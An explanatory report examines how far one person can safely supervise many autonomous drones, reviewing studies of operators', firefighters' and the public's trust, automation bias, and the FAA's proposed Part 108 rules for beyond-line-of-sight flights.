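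An hour in a simulator is also a weak test of boredom. An event occurred in every other ten-minute period. The pilots wore sensors, and researchers asked them questions every few minutes, which would help anyone stay awake. On a real shift, hours may pass without an event that needs the pilot.

Giving a bored pilot more drones would probably not relieve the boredom. In the Wing experiment, measured workload was the same with 76 drones as with about 30. The extra drones would add to the pilot's work mainly on the rare day when many needed help at once.

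Hunt and colleagues cite research in which people controlling drones performed better when their workload varied than when it stayed constant. For a delivery pilot, that could mean mixing monitoring with other useful work that the pilot can drop as soon as a drone needs attention.

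## Who trusts autonomous drones, and does their trust match the evidence?

Many study participants accept autonomous drones if a person stays involved. Their trust depends mostly on their own experience, the purpose of the flight and the organisation behind it. They hardly mention failure rates, perhaps because companies rarely publish them. Most of the studies are small, and few interviewees had ever supervised several drones at once.

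### Drone operators

Operators tend to trust a drone more once they have spent time flying it. In *Trustworthy UAV relationships*, Parnell, Fischer and colleagues interviewed six operators by video call, all men aged 26 to 52 with 6 to 400 logged hours. Each described a flight he had worked on, such as a search or a trip to gather data in a remote area, and answered questions about when he had and had not trusted the drone. The researchers sorted the answers into categories and counted them.

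When the operators talked about trusting a single drone, they most often mentioned past experience (23 times) and the drone's current condition (17 times). The interviewers had asked about past experience, which probably inflated that count. The categories were also hard to apply. Two other researchers sorted about a tenth of the material and at first agreed with the original sorting only about 40 per cent of the time. The operators' explanations are therefore more useful than the ranking.

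One operator no longer looked at his aircraft in flight, because he knew it was "solid" and had systems monitoring its health. Another found it hard to regain trust after a fault, especially once the drone was out of sight and he had no other way to check what it was doing. A third wanted the sound and look of the drone to match the data on his screen. A pilot supervising deliveries from another state can't make that comparison, so they have to trust the screen as well as the drone.

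None of the six had flown a swarm, a group of drones that coordinate with each other, so their answers about swarms were hypothetical. They had little confidence that a swarm would work as a unit, and wanted to know what the other drones would do if one failed. One operator imagined half of the drones landing to make way for an approaching aircraft while the rest, too far away to need to, kept flying. An operator who didn't know the reason could mistake this for a serious fault. Another worried about dealing with one stray drone "at the same time as managing your other nine".

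These operators had mixed views of automation. The one who imagined the half-landed swarm was very concerned about current systems for avoiding other aircraft, but thought people might eventually find such systems better than a human lookout because software doesn't get bored.

British drone professionals were more eager to give each pilot several drones. For *UK Commercial Drone Industry*, Jackman (2023) held three two-hour online focus groups with 21 people, in partnership with the industry's trade association. Several participants wanted to move away from having one person per drone. One described 1,000 drones carrying medical supplies between hospitals and said, "we don't want 1000 pilots". Another pointed out that the law would have to change first.

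One participant disagreed and expected each aircraft to keep its own operator or crew for the foreseeable future, because automation would first need "mountains of gathered data".

The focus groups are better evidence of what the industry wants than of how much it trusts its drones. Participants were discussing how to grow the business, and the cost of 1,000 salaries is a good reason to want fewer pilots, whether or not the drones are ready. Parnell and colleagues asked about times when something had gone wrong, which drew out more doubts.

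### Emergency crews

Firefighters have worked alongside drones that they believed were autonomous. For *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024), Li, Katsiuba and colleagues joined exercises by two volunteer fire departments in Switzerland in autumn 2022, one simulating a building fire and the other a forest fire. The 95 participants were 67 firefighters and commanders, 22 bystanders and six people playing victims. The researchers interviewed 50 of them afterwards.

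The larger of two drones gave a view from above, lit up victims with a spotlight and broadcast messages to people through a loudspeaker. The smaller one searched inside the building or among the trees. A drone officer watched the video on a tablet and told the commander what mattered. The drones could reach the fire 5 to 10 minutes before the firefighters, and participants often named the time saved as a benefit.

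A hidden person controlled the drones, partly to keep everyone safe. The exercises therefore show how people react to a drone they believe is flying itself, but they are not evidence that software could have done the job. If the firefighters came away with more trust in autonomous drones, the reason may have been the skill of a human pilot.

Many participants thought semi-autonomous drones would suit them best, with the drone suggesting options and a firefighter deciding. One of the officers who planned the exercises imagined a drone recommending the best location and the commander simply agreeing. Higher-ranking firefighters were more open to letting drones decide, because a machine can weigh many factors quickly and might make fewer mistakes. Others wanted people to make the moral choices in a rescue because they felt machines lack empathy.

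Thai firefighters, too, often preferred updates from a dedicated drone pilot to information from an autonomous drone alone, according to interviews used in *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones* (Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues, 2025). A coordinator said automated alerts could be ambiguous, so the team asked the pilot to confirm them before acting. Another firefighter preferred a call from a human operator because an automated audio message might leave out important context. The position paper does not give the number of interviews, so it is unclear how common these views are.

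In both countries, firefighters wanted someone to interpret what the drone had found, but that person doesn't have to be the pilot. One pilot could supervise aircraft for several fire crews if each crew had its own drone officer to interpret the images, although this would save fewer staff than the ratio of pilots to drones suggests. If the pilot also interpreted the images, two crews might need an answer at the same time, and one would have to wait.

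### Software that decides who may fly

Software could also decide which drones may take off. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Engineering Fair and Equitable Software Systems for Managing Low-Altitude Airspace Authorizations*, surveyed people about such a system for the United States, where reviewers assess detailed flight requests by hand. Each respondent decided whether to approve each of five invented requests, chosen at random from a set of nine. The requests described the pilot, drone, conditions and mission.

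Of 96 responses, 46 were complete enough to use. Most respondents were certified drone pilots or hobbyists, recruited at an airport open day, through a group for emergency responders and on internet forums. Pilots of helicopters and light aircraft, who face the most risk if regulators wrongly approve a drone, did not appear as a separate group. Their associations have argued for caution in submissions to regulators.

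Some respondents rejected the idea outright, and one wrote, "Don't use AI for this." Others would accept software for simple requests if a person monitored it and handled the complex ones. One insisted that "the human element cannot be taken out of the equation." These comments came from an optional part of the survey, so they show the range of opinions better than they show how common each one was.

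The respondents often disagreed with each other as well. In one request, a novice who had crashed a different drone into a house wanted to inspect a building in good conditions. Eleven people approved the flight, 13 refused and two were unsure. Ten of the 16 certified pilots refused, compared with three of the ten other respondents. Certified pilots also approved fewer flights than the others across the survey. Gohar and colleagues suggest that the pilots' training made them more careful, or that the short descriptions left out details they would have wanted.

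If people can't agree on which flights to allow, it is hard to test whether software makes the right decision. A respondent who distrusts the software because they disagree with its decisions might also distrust half of the human reviewers.

### The public

Most research on public opinion of drones concerns their uses. Jackman cites a 2021 survey by the telecoms company BT, which found that the British public generally accepted drones that benefit society but was warier of purely commercial ones. In a public discussion exercise the following year, participants thought drones were justified for emergency services and inspections of dangerous places. They expected home delivery to add the most drones to the skies.

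Experts have a similar picture of what the public thinks. For *Trusting the Sky!* (2025), Ning Wang interviewed 25 people who work with drones in Switzerland. They expected the public to accept medical and rescue flights most readily. In *Intricate and Multifaceted Socio-Ethical Dilemmas Facing the Development of Drone Technology* (2025), 23 scientists at a Saudi research centre predicted high approval for drones in disaster management, agriculture and science. These scientists were all colleagues guessing what other people think, so their predictions add little to the direct surveys.

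The Swiss experts thought people were afraid of drones falling on them, filming them and filling the sky in swarms. The experts mostly did not share these fears. "There is so much technology behind it and we trust it," one said. Some suspected they overestimated the public's hostility, because they usually hear only from people who complain.

Several experts hoped that rescue flights would get people used to drones, so that they would accept deliveries later. One doubted this, since people may tolerate emergency drones because emergencies are rare, whereas a delivery company will fly more if business is good. Support for medical drones is therefore a poor guide to support for deliveries, where companies have the most to gain from giving one pilot many aircraft.

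Trust in institutions also affects trust in drones. The Swiss experts believed people would assume a drone from the national railway was there for a good reason and in competent hands. Some thought a popular supermarket could introduce drone deliveries more easily than an unknown shop. The experts disagreed about whether the public trusts companies or government bodies more.

Residents cannot test drones themselves, so it is sensible for them to rely on an institution that has. A regulator's certificate is useful evidence as long as the regulator also enforces its rules, which some of the experts doubted. A supermarket's reputation is much weaker evidence, because people came to trust it by buying groceries.

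People also want to know what a drone is doing. Lingam, Franssen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 experts for *Challenges and Future Directions for Human-Drone Interaction Research* and concluded that uncertainty about this affects how risky a drone seems. The bystanders in the Swiss fire exercises, for example, didn't see the drones as representing the fire service, so they were reluctant to follow an unexplained instruction and wanted to hear more about the fire. They suggested putting blue lights or fire service symbols on the drones and publicising them locally beforehand.

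The exercises also showed that caution about a drone's instructions can be reasonable. Two groups of bystanders were standing close together when the drone told people to walk along a fence, and it was briefly unclear which group the instruction was for. If both groups had obeyed, they could have walked into each other.

### Would the public accept a shared operator?

Someone can accept delivery drones and still object to one pilot supervising 20 of them. None of the public research above compares drones that have their own pilot with drones that share one. The Swiss study comes closest. Its bystanders met drones that they thought had no pilot, and many of those interviewed had reservations about full autonomy, but no one asked them about a pilot who was on duty and busy with other drones.

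Comments from three of the Swiss experts suggest that people find a human presence reassuring. One thought people fear a technology less when they know a human is involved, even if the risk stays the same. Another compared drones with airliners, where passengers like having pilots in the cockpit although the autopilot does much of the flying. A third described hikers who see a drone but never find its pilot, and wonder why it is there.

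A worried neighbour can see and talk to a pilot standing beside a drone. One of Jackman's participants wondered how companies would keep the public's confidence once the pilot was out of sight.

People who see a Wing delivery drone overhead can't tell whether its remote pilot is watching one aircraft or 20. If they have heard that a pilot monitors every flight, they may assume each drone has its own pilot. Their acceptance would then depend partly on a mistake, and could fade once they learned the actual ratio. Or they might not care, as long as they had someone to call.

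A survey could test this by describing the same delivery to everyone and changing only who supervises the drone. Some people would read that the drone had its own pilot, others that its pilot was supervising 20 drones, and others that nobody was watching. If every version gave the same failure rate, differences in the answers would show how much people value the operator apart from any effect on safety. The researchers could then tell some of them that drones with a shared pilot fail less often, and see whether that changed their minds.

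### How much trust can experience justify?

People learn how a drone behaves by using it, but their experience is a poor guide to how often it fails. The most experienced operator in Parnell and colleagues' interviews had logged 400 hours. Even if he had never had a failure, by the rule of three those hours would exclude only failure rates above about one per 130 hours. European regulators allow one loss of control per 1,000 hours at SAIL III, a medium level of risk.

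A commander in the Swiss exercises would never take a drone on a real mission without practising with it ten times. That may well be enough to learn the controls and the drone's limits. But a drone that fails on one flight in four still has about a 6 per cent chance of completing ten flights without failing. The commander could therefore learn to work well with a drone that was much too unreliable for the job.

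A longer record helps, but people can still infer too much from it. One person who commented on Gohar and colleagues' survey argued that small drones have a perfect record as measured by deaths, and that the FAA is too strict. But deaths are so rare that even a million deliveries without one are too few to show that a drone meets the European safety target.

The survey's respondents also gave the least weight to the drone's history, which would have helped them, and the most to the weather and the nature of the mission. Gohar and colleagues opened with a case in which the history mattered. A six-rotor drone suffered radio interference, climbed without a command and nearly crashed, so its team grounded it for repairs. A few days later, another pilot flew it unrepaired. The interference returned and the drone crashed.

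A crash can also lead people to trust drones too little or too much. The Swiss experts thought that the public sees a crash as proof that drones are unsafe, while engineers see it as a chance to improve them. The two Zurich accidents in 2019 give some support to each view. Matternet's repairs after the first accident made the drone safer but did not rule out undiscovered faults, and the second crash had a different cause.

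### One faulty drone among many

A person who supervises several drones has to decide how much to trust each one. The "pull-down effect" occurs when one unreliable part of a system lowers a person's trust in the reliable parts. Psychologists also call this system-wide trust, and they call it component-specific trust when a person judges each part on its own record.

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested whether people judge automated aids separately or as one system. In a task that simulated flying a drone, 36 participants followed a moving target while watching two gauges. Each gauge had an automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. The participants combined their experience of both aids into one estimate of how reliable the whole system was.

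Suppose one aid is always right and the other is right 70 per cent of the time. Someone who averages them will treat both as 85 per cent reliable, so they will waste time checking the good aid and won't check the bad one enough. The term "pull-down" leaves out the fact that the good aid's record also raises trust in the bad one.

An effect seen with two gauges in one aircraft may not occur with a fleet. *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) tested for it among people supervising several autonomous systems. According to Parnell and colleagues, the effect did appear in a realistic simulation with several drones.

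Experienced people may be less likely to let one unreliable drone lower their trust in the others. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics of trust within human machine teams* describes an experiment in which one unreliable drone caused no statistically significant drop in experienced fighter pilots' trust in the reliable ones. The pilots seemed to judge each drone separately. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but its result suggests that experiments with less experienced people may exaggerate the problem for trained supervisors.

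The effect would add a lot to a pilot's workload in a large fleet. Suppose a pilot has 20 drones and one starts giving false alarms. Checking that drone for ten seconds every two minutes takes about 8 per cent of the pilot's time. If the pilot loses trust in all 20, checking each of them as often would take 200 seconds every two minutes, which is impossible.

Averaging could also hide a bad drone in a large fleet. If nine drones are always right and one is right 70 per cent of the time, the average is 97 per cent. A pilot who judged every drone by that average would trust the bad one far too much, while trusting the other nine only slightly less than they deserve.

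A software fault can affect every drone, so losing trust in the whole fleet is sometimes the right response, as it would have been after the first of the two Amazon drones fell in Oregon. But if a bird damages one drone's propeller, the pilot has no reason to trust the other drones less.

Calibrated trust therefore depends on the cause of a failure, which the pilot often doesn't know at first. The pilot can reasonably trust the whole fleet less until someone finds the cause, and then trust the unaffected drones again. A pilot who still distrusts them after an engineer traces the fault to one damaged propeller is showing the pull-down effect.

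### Trusting the machine over other evidence

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking or properly weighing other evidence. A person may miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or do the wrong thing because the machine recommended it.

A firefighter in the Swiss exercises warned that search crews might get used to having a drone, say that it "went looking and it didn't find anything", and so fail to look again themselves. Another worried that people would rely too much on the drone's information or misinterpret it.

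How much a crew should rely on an empty search depends on how many victims the drone would normally find. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone is in a building. If the drone finds 90 per cent of victims and reports nobody, the chance that someone is still inside is:

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 0.09

The chance is about 9 per cent, or about 29 per cent if the drone finds only 60 per cent of victims. The message on the screen is the same in both cases, so a crew that doesn't know the drone's detection rate can't tell how urgently it needs to search again. Even 9 per cent would usually be enough to send someone in if it was safe.

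The semi-autonomous drones that many of the firefighters preferred would not remove this risk. If the drone suggests a plan and the commander decides, the commander adds safety only by checking the plan. A tired commander who has accepted 50 good suggestions in a row may accept the next one without thinking.

Supervising more drones makes the bias harder to avoid. A pilot with one drone can check its data for problems the software has missed, but a pilot with 20 has to rely on alerts for most of the drones, and is usually right to. Suppose the fleet has an average of one problem a day that needs the pilot, and the software detects 99 per cent of these problems. A pilot who relied on alerts alone would get a correct one almost every day and miss a problem about once every 100 days. After three months of correct alerts, the pilot would have good reason to stop looking for problems the software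 had missed.

Automation bias may also have contributed to the Melbourne light show accident. The software marked the early errors as needing only monitoring, and the copilot did not connect them with the wind. But the crew were under pressure, so trusting the software too much is only one possible explanation.

### How trust changes during a flight

A person's trust in an aircraft can change within minutes, and so can how much trust the situation requires. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, studied this in a two-seat aeroplane that can fly with or without a pilot on board. The Canadian company Ribbit fitted it with software that lets it taxi, take off, cruise and land. The tests ran from 2021 to 2023 and produced about 200 hours of data.

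Two test pilots and three engineers later watched cockpit videos, studied the flight data and rated how much they had trusted the software, from 0 for no trust to 1 for absolute trust. They also estimated the threshold of trust they needed to leave the software in control. When the threshold rose above their trust, the person took over.

| Phase | Trust needed | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Very little | The aircraft moved slowly and predictably |
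| Takeoff | More as the aircraft gained speed | Vibration, wind and little height in which to recover from a mistake |
| Cruise | Less than during takeoff | There was more height, and the flight was steady |
| Landing | The most | The aircraft had to follow a precise path while slowing down close to the ground |

During the cruise, the crew's trust largely matched the software's performance. The software always gave a smoother ride than the test pilot and held its course more precisely, and the crew slowly came to trust it more as they watched.

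At other times, the pilots' trust depended more on how the flight felt. If the nose suddenly dipped just after takeoff, the pilot became stressed and trusted the software less, even when the movement was safe. Some tests required the crew to rock the aircraft back and forth to measure its stability. The pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew the software had finer control.

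Pilots sometimes took over steering on the ground because they were impatient, rather than worried about safety, as the software taxied more gently than a person would. A company that counted every takeover as a sign of distrust, or as an accident prevented, would misread these cases.

The ratings are only a rough guide. The crew made them from memory and recordings after the flights, when they already knew how each one had ended. Five of the paper's seven authors work for Ribbit. The onboard pilots also felt every movement and could have been hurt in a crash, unlike a delivery pilot at a desk, who may be calmer about a harmless dip but slower to sense that something is wrong.

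During takeoff and landing, the test pilot kept a hand over the switch that turned the software off. A pilot with one drone could do the same, but a pilot with 20 drones in the air on 12-minute flights couldn't do it for each of them, because one lands every 36 seconds on average and another takes off just as often. That pilot has to rely on the software in the two phases when these test crews were most ready to take over.

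## What does United States law require, and what would the proposed rule change?

United States law lets a remote pilot fly one small drone at a time, and a company needs its own approval from the FAA to assign each pilot more. In August 2025 the agency proposed new rules, Part 108, for flights beyond visual line of sight. Software would fly the drones, an employee without a pilot certificate could oversee them, and the company would be responsible for their safety. The proposal isn't law, and the final text was still under White House review on 8 December 2026, the day after Congress's deadline for issuing it.

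### The one-drone limit

Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations has covered most commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds since 2016. Under *14 C.F.R. § 107.35*, no one may steer, command or act as visual observer for more than one drone at a time. A company therefore can't have one observer watch the sky for five drones unless the FAA waives the limit for observers as well as pilots.

The person steering a drone must hold a remote pilot certificate or work under the direct supervision of someone who does, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

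The FAA reasoned in 2016 that a crew member's duties were "a concentration-intensive activity", so it limited the number of drones a person could operate at once, according to text reproduced by Rupprecht Law, an aviation law firm. That argument is weaker for a delivery drone that steers itself than for the hand-steered drones most pilots flew at the time. The FAA made the limit waivable, so it can allow exceptions for self-steering drones.

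To get a waiver, an applicant must fully describe the planned operation and show that it can be safe under the waiver's terms. Part 107 has no minimum number of test hours and no formula for the number of drones a waiver can allow, so the FAA decides whether the applicant's case is convincing. The agency can then add conditions, as it did in Wing's waiver for 100 drones per pilot.

The FAA can't waive the line-of-sight rule in Part 107 for a company that carries other people's property for payment. So Wing can't use its 100-drone waiver for ordinary shop deliveries, and delivery companies also need approval under a different part of the regulations.

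### Deliveries under Part 135

Part 135 regulates charter airlines and other small air carriers. The FAA's web page on drone delivery describes it as the only path for small drones to carry other people's property for payment beyond visual line of sight. A delivery company needs an air carrier certificate and exemptions from rules that make no sense without anyone on board, such as the requirement to carry the flight manual in the aircraft. To get an exemption, the company has to explain why the exemption would serve the public interest and would not reduce safety.

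Part 107's one-drone limit doesn't apply to these flights. Each company's approvals set the number of drones per pilot, so Wing's pilots in Virginia could be limited to two, while later criteria for the Hummingbird allow up to 20.

The quality of the evidence also varies. The FAA needs to know whether one person can cope with that many drones when something goes wrong. Of the cases described earlier, including Hylio's flight history, only Wing's tests of the Hummingbird measure this.

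The drone industry's main trade group, the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), wants standard rules to replace the current waivers and exemptions. AUVSI's *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* describes them as a patchwork that has allowed new uses of drones but made those uses hard to expand.

### Permits, certificates and two new jobs

The FAA (2025) intends Part 108 to give companies a predictable way to fly drones at low altitude beyond visual line of sight. It would cover parcel delivery, farming, aerial surveying, public safety and other uses. Flights would stay at or below 400 feet and start from sites with controlled access, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. Each company would need approval for the area where it planned to fly.

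Smaller and less risky operations would need a permit, which the FAA could issue promptly. Companies with bigger fleets, heavier drones or faster drones would need an operating certificate. For a certificate, the FAA would examine the company more thoroughly and require a training programme and a safety management system, which is an organised way of finding and reducing risks.

The maximum fleet size under a permit would depend on the type of work. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), a lawyer's summary of the proposal, lists a limit of 100 aircraft for parcel delivery, each weighing no more than 55 pounds, and one aircraft for recreational flying. A company with five sites like Wing's, each with 24 drones, would have 120 aircraft and would need a certificate if all of them counted toward the limit. Amazon would need a certificate to fly even one MK30, because the drone weighs more than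 80 pounds.

The proposal also has five categories of population density, with stricter requirements for denser areas. A delivery permit would cover the first three. No company could fly drones over large open-air gatherings such as concerts.

An operations supervisor and a flight coordinator would take over the work of the pilot in command. The supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and for making sure that staff were trained. The coordinator would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate from the FAA, so the company would judge the coordinator's competence. Both would have to pass a government security check, which could include fingerprints and criminal records.

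Under Part 107, the remote pilot in command is directly responsible for the flight. Nilsson describes the proposed rule as moving responsibility for safety from that pilot to the organisation and its managers.

| | Part 107 | Part 135 with exemptions | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees the flight | Remote pilot in command | Pilot in command | Flight coordinator |
| Does that person need an FAA pilot certificate? | Yes | Yes | No |
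| Drones per person | One, unless the FAA waives the limit | Depends on the company's approvals | No more than the person can safely manage, with FAA review of plans to fly several |
| Who is mainly responsible for safety | The pilot in command | The pilot in command and the air carrier | The company, through its operations supervisor |

### How many drones could one coordinator oversee?

Summaries of the proposal disagree on how many drones one person could oversee at once. Pilot Institute, a company that trains drone pilots, says coordinators can monitor several drones at once. In Zoldi's report on the industry meeting, speakers said one supervisor could oversee a whole fleet in some situations but only one drone in others, even if the drones flew themselves.

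According to the FAA's fact sheet, the agency would judge each company's plan to fly several drones on its own merits. Nilsson reads the proposed section 108.210(b) as barring a company from assigning a coordinator more aircraft than that person could safely manage, both in normal conditions and in an emergency.

Together, the two accounts mean that one coordinator could oversee several drones if the FAA had accepted the company's plan and the coordinator could handle that many when things went wrong. Neither account gives a fixed number of drones per coordinator. Zoldi's speakers may have had in mind companies without an accepted plan, which would be limited to one drone per person. The fact sheet doesn't confirm that limit, though, or explain how the FAA would judge a plan.

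The fleet limits don't determine how many drones one person can oversee either. A company with a permit for up to 100 delivery drones might still need ten coordinators to oversee them.

The number of drones a person can safely manage in an emergency also depends on which emergencies the company has to plan for. If one drone out of 20 loses a motor, the coordinator has one problem to handle, but a gust front could cause problems for all 20 at once. A company that planned only for single failures could justify assigning many more drones to each coordinator than one that planned for a gust front, unless the drones could all find safe landing places by themselves.

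The proposal would therefore replace many individual waivers with standard rules but keep case-by-case decisions about staffing. Companies would still benefit because they would no longer need separate permission to fly beyond visual line of sight.

The proposed record-keeping could eventually help the FAA make these decisions. Companies would record the time and length of each flight and the name of the person assigned to it, so an investigator could work out how many drones each coordinator had in the air at any moment. They would also have to report flight hours, unplanned landings and losses of control to the FAA. Researchers have lacked these figures. But the fact sheet's list of reports does not include successful interventions, so it would still be hard to tell how many accidents the coordinators had prevented.

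### Commands in place of manual control

Flight coordinators would give the drone high-level commands instead of steering it, according to DLA Piper (2025), a law firm that reviewed the public comments. Matternet's flight directors in Zurich worked similarly, using four commands that included "land" and "hold". The FAA calls such controls "simplified user interaction", and Pilot Institute explains that they reduce the need for a person in the loop.

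The change would make little difference to Wing, whose pilots already work without a joystick, but it would matter much more to companies whose pilots sometimes take over. Aloft, which makes software for drone operations, told the FAA that most flights beyond visual line of sight combine automation with human control, and that companies had proved this safe under thousands of waivers. The number of waivers measures how often the FAA has accepted the practice, but not how safe the flights were.

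The proposed rule could also exclude drones that operators already own. In Autonomy Global's *Drone Policy Update*, a panellist named Sugahara said that a drone with manual control would not be eligible under Part 108, so ordinary Part 107 pilots would have to buy new aircraft. An inspection company could have to replace a drone with a good safety record because it has manual controls.

Pilot Institute objected that coordinators couldn't take manual control if satellite navigation failed, DroneXL (2025) reports. The first Zurich accident partly supports this objection, because Swiss investigators thought a pilot who could see the drone might have landed it. But the flight director was in a control room. A pilot there needs a working video link and time to understand the picture to land a drone by hand, and the software released the parachute after only five seconds. Software that can land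 without satellite navigation would help in more cases than manual control would.

Manual control also makes it harder to supervise many drones, because steering one takes a person's attention away from the rest. A company could have a second person steer, but it would have to keep that person on duty.

Police work is harder to fit into the proposal. An officer who follows a suspect through back gardens changes the drone's path every few seconds, which neither "hold" nor "return" can do. The coordinator could perhaps mark a moving person on a screen and let the software follow, if the drone had a reliable tracking feature.

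One suggested compromise is to keep the proposal largely as it is and add a separate pathway for low-risk flights. In an article published by DroneXL (2025), supporters of the compromise describe three categories of flight in which a certificated remote pilot would steer by hand or use simple preprogrammed routes. The pilot would be responsible for the flight and always able to take part in it. Inspectors and surveyors could then keep their current drones, but the compromise would do little to reduce the number of pilots because each flight would still need one.

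### Should coordinators need a certificate?

The FAA wouldn't require a certificate because pilots do less and less. DroneXL (2025) quotes the agency as saying that the industry relies on technology rather than human intervention to keep flights safe. The FAA doesn't think a certificate designed for pilots who control an aircraft from its flight deck suits the drones covered by Part 108.

Transport unions disagree. The Transportation Trades Department (TTD) represents 39 unions, including those of airline pilots and air traffic controllers. TTD's *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing “Beyond Visual Line of Sight”* (2025) argues that a pilot who moves to the ground keeps many of the same duties, including avoiding other aircraft and monitoring displays. TTD wants the FAA to hold remote pilots to the same standard as commercial pilots, with licences that depend on how complex their flights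 are.

TTD also argues that the proposed five hours of supervised flight experience is too little, comparing it with at least 25 hours of revenue flying under a check pilot's supervision in other commercial aviation. The proposal would let coordinators count training flights toward the five hours. TTD argues that the first supervised experience should be on a real commercial flight, because training never fully reproduces one.

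More hours would make a coordinator familiar with ordinary work but would seldom include a real emergency. If each drone has a serious failure once in 10,000 hours, a trainee who oversees 20 drones for five hours covers 100 flight hours and has a 1 per cent chance of seeing one. Over 25 hours, the chance rises to about 5 per cent. Coordinators would learn more about emergencies from simulations like those the Wing pilots faced. Most of those pilots did better the second time the weather turned bad.

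Simulators can also leave out parts of the job, so TTD's point about real flights still has some merit. Wing's, for example, left out most conversations with staff at the launch sites, and a new coordinator needs to learn how those interrupt the work.

There is some evidence that regular training helps crop-spraying pilots. According to NAAA's *Comments on FAA-2025-1908* (2025), incidents of spray drifting off target fell by 26 per cent in the five years after a safety programme became part of the pilots' annual curriculum. Better nozzles or navigation may have contributed. The figure also comes from experienced pilots who kept up their training, so it supports annual training more than any particular certificate.

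New applicants for the current remote pilot certificate have to pass a written test but don't have to fly, and the test doesn't measure whether they can find one failing drone among 20. A useful certificate for coordinators would need a practical test on the system they were going to use, with several drones in trouble at once. The proposed rule would let a company run such a test itself, but without a common standard, a coordinator could fail at one company and get the same job at another.

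In *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, Duquette, a former licensed aircraft dispatcher, wants more accountability for anyone who makes operational decisions. Dispatchers plan airline flights and follow their progress from the ground. They need an FAA certificate even though they don't fly the aircraft and may handle several flights at once. This makes their job a closer precedent for the flight coordinator than an airline pilot's, although a dispatcher's error can endanger hundreds of passengers and a coordinator's usually can't.

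Drone companies like the shift to company responsibility. Zoldi's speakers thought it would keep individual pilots from bearing too much liability and let companies fit training to the job. But they complained about the paperwork, especially the maintenance records for every aircraft and part.

### Who has to give way?

Private pilots object most strongly to the proposed right-of-way rules. At present, right of way depends largely on how easily an aircraft can manoeuvre, and a drone pilot must yield to crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, a Part 108 drone would have the right of way over crewed aircraft, but it would have to yield to any aircraft that was broadcasting its position by ADS-B or a similar device, arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport, or flying in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C). It would also have to yield over the most densely populated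 areas.

Who has to give way affects a flight coordinator's workload. If the drone has to avoid every aircraft, its software or a person has to find the ones that don't broadcast their position. The Wing pilots in the simulator already spent more time looking at the traffic display than at anything else. If aircraft that don't broadcast have to give way, the company has less to do, but it relies on pilots who may not know the drone is there.

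AOPA (2025), the private pilots' association, doubts that those pilots could see the drone, citing a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study of aircraft flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports. In every case the researchers modelled, a pilot's chance of spotting a small drone was far less than 50 per cent, and it was well under 10 per cent for drones like those hobbyists fly. Delivery drones can be larger, so the lowest figures may not apply to them, but a rule that relies on pilots seeing the drone is still weak if most of them won't see it.

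AOPA also points out that drones are very manoeuvrable and that many can stop in mid-air, unlike light aeroplanes. It wants crewed aircraft to have priority everywhere except in narrow cases, such as when a drone is hovering close to a structure it is inspecting. Helicopter companies make a similar demand. VAI's *Part 108* also calls for a way to enforce the 400-foot ceiling, and for FAA audits of the data services that would keep drones apart.

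The proposed requirement to detect aircraft that don't broadcast would apply mainly in Class B and C airspace, where the FAA considers the risk of collision higher, and over the most densely populated areas. AOPA wants the requirement everywhere. It argues that crop sprayers, seaplanes and emergency helicopters often fly low in other places, where they aren't required to carry ADS-B, and that ADS-B is less reliable near the ground. AOPA expected other organisations to supply evidence of how much traffic there is. The two sides disagree mainly on how often a drone would meet a low-flying aircraft, so a count of such aircraft in a few farming areas would be useful.

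Zoldi's speakers replied that radar, cameras or microphones good enough to find such aircraft cost too much for most small drones and don't work well enough yet. But at least one delivery company, Zipline, already uses drones with microphones that can detect aircraft up to 2 miles away. A firm with three inspection drones may not be able to afford similar equipment, and it may not need it if its drones stay close to power lines, which pilots already avoid.

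AOPA thinks drone companies, as the newcomers, should pay for detection equipment on every drone, rather than private pilots having to pay for broadcasting devices. Cheap portable broadcasting devices could narrow the dispute. AOPA supports their development, and Zoldi's speakers welcomed the plan to allow them in the United States. But some pilots will still fly without one, and some devices will fail.

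A coordinator couldn't easily make up for a drone that failed to detect an aircraft. If a light aircraft at 100 knots and a delivery drone at 60 miles an hour fly straight towards each other, they close a gap of 2 miles in about 41 seconds. That may be enough time for someone who is watching a single drone and gets an immediate alert, but it leaves little margin for someone overseeing 20 drones who is already dealing with another problem.

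Supporters of the proposal think its critics exaggerate. Furchtgott-Roth, in a comment hosted by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that the FAA's strong safety margins and backup measures keep the risk to crewed flights as low as reasonably possible. TTD doesn't want manufacturers or operating companies to certify their own collision-avoidance systems, and calls for the FAA to validate each system before approving any flights. Backup measures reduce risk, but two systems that both depend on an aircraft's broadcast will both miss an aircraft that isn't broadcasting.

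### Stricter than today's approvals?

Many drone companies think the proposal would take away freedoms they already have. Zoldi reports that the overwhelming majority of companies at a meeting held to discuss the proposal's faults said they would have to stop their current operations. These companies may not represent the whole industry, and some might have been able to resume after getting a new permit.

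Under the proposed rule, a permit would limit the size of a public safety agency's fleet, while the nationwide waivers these agencies have now set no such limit. Flights close to structures would have simpler rules because crewed aircraft rarely fly there. The FAA proposed a distance of 50 feet, but some utilities and pipeline companies already have permission to fly 100 to 200 feet above their equipment.

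The FAA would map population density with a national dataset called LandScan USA, which speakers said was so coarse that it could put a small city or a university campus in the highest density category. A company inspecting a substation near the campus might then need a certificate or expensive detection equipment, even if nobody was under the drone's route.

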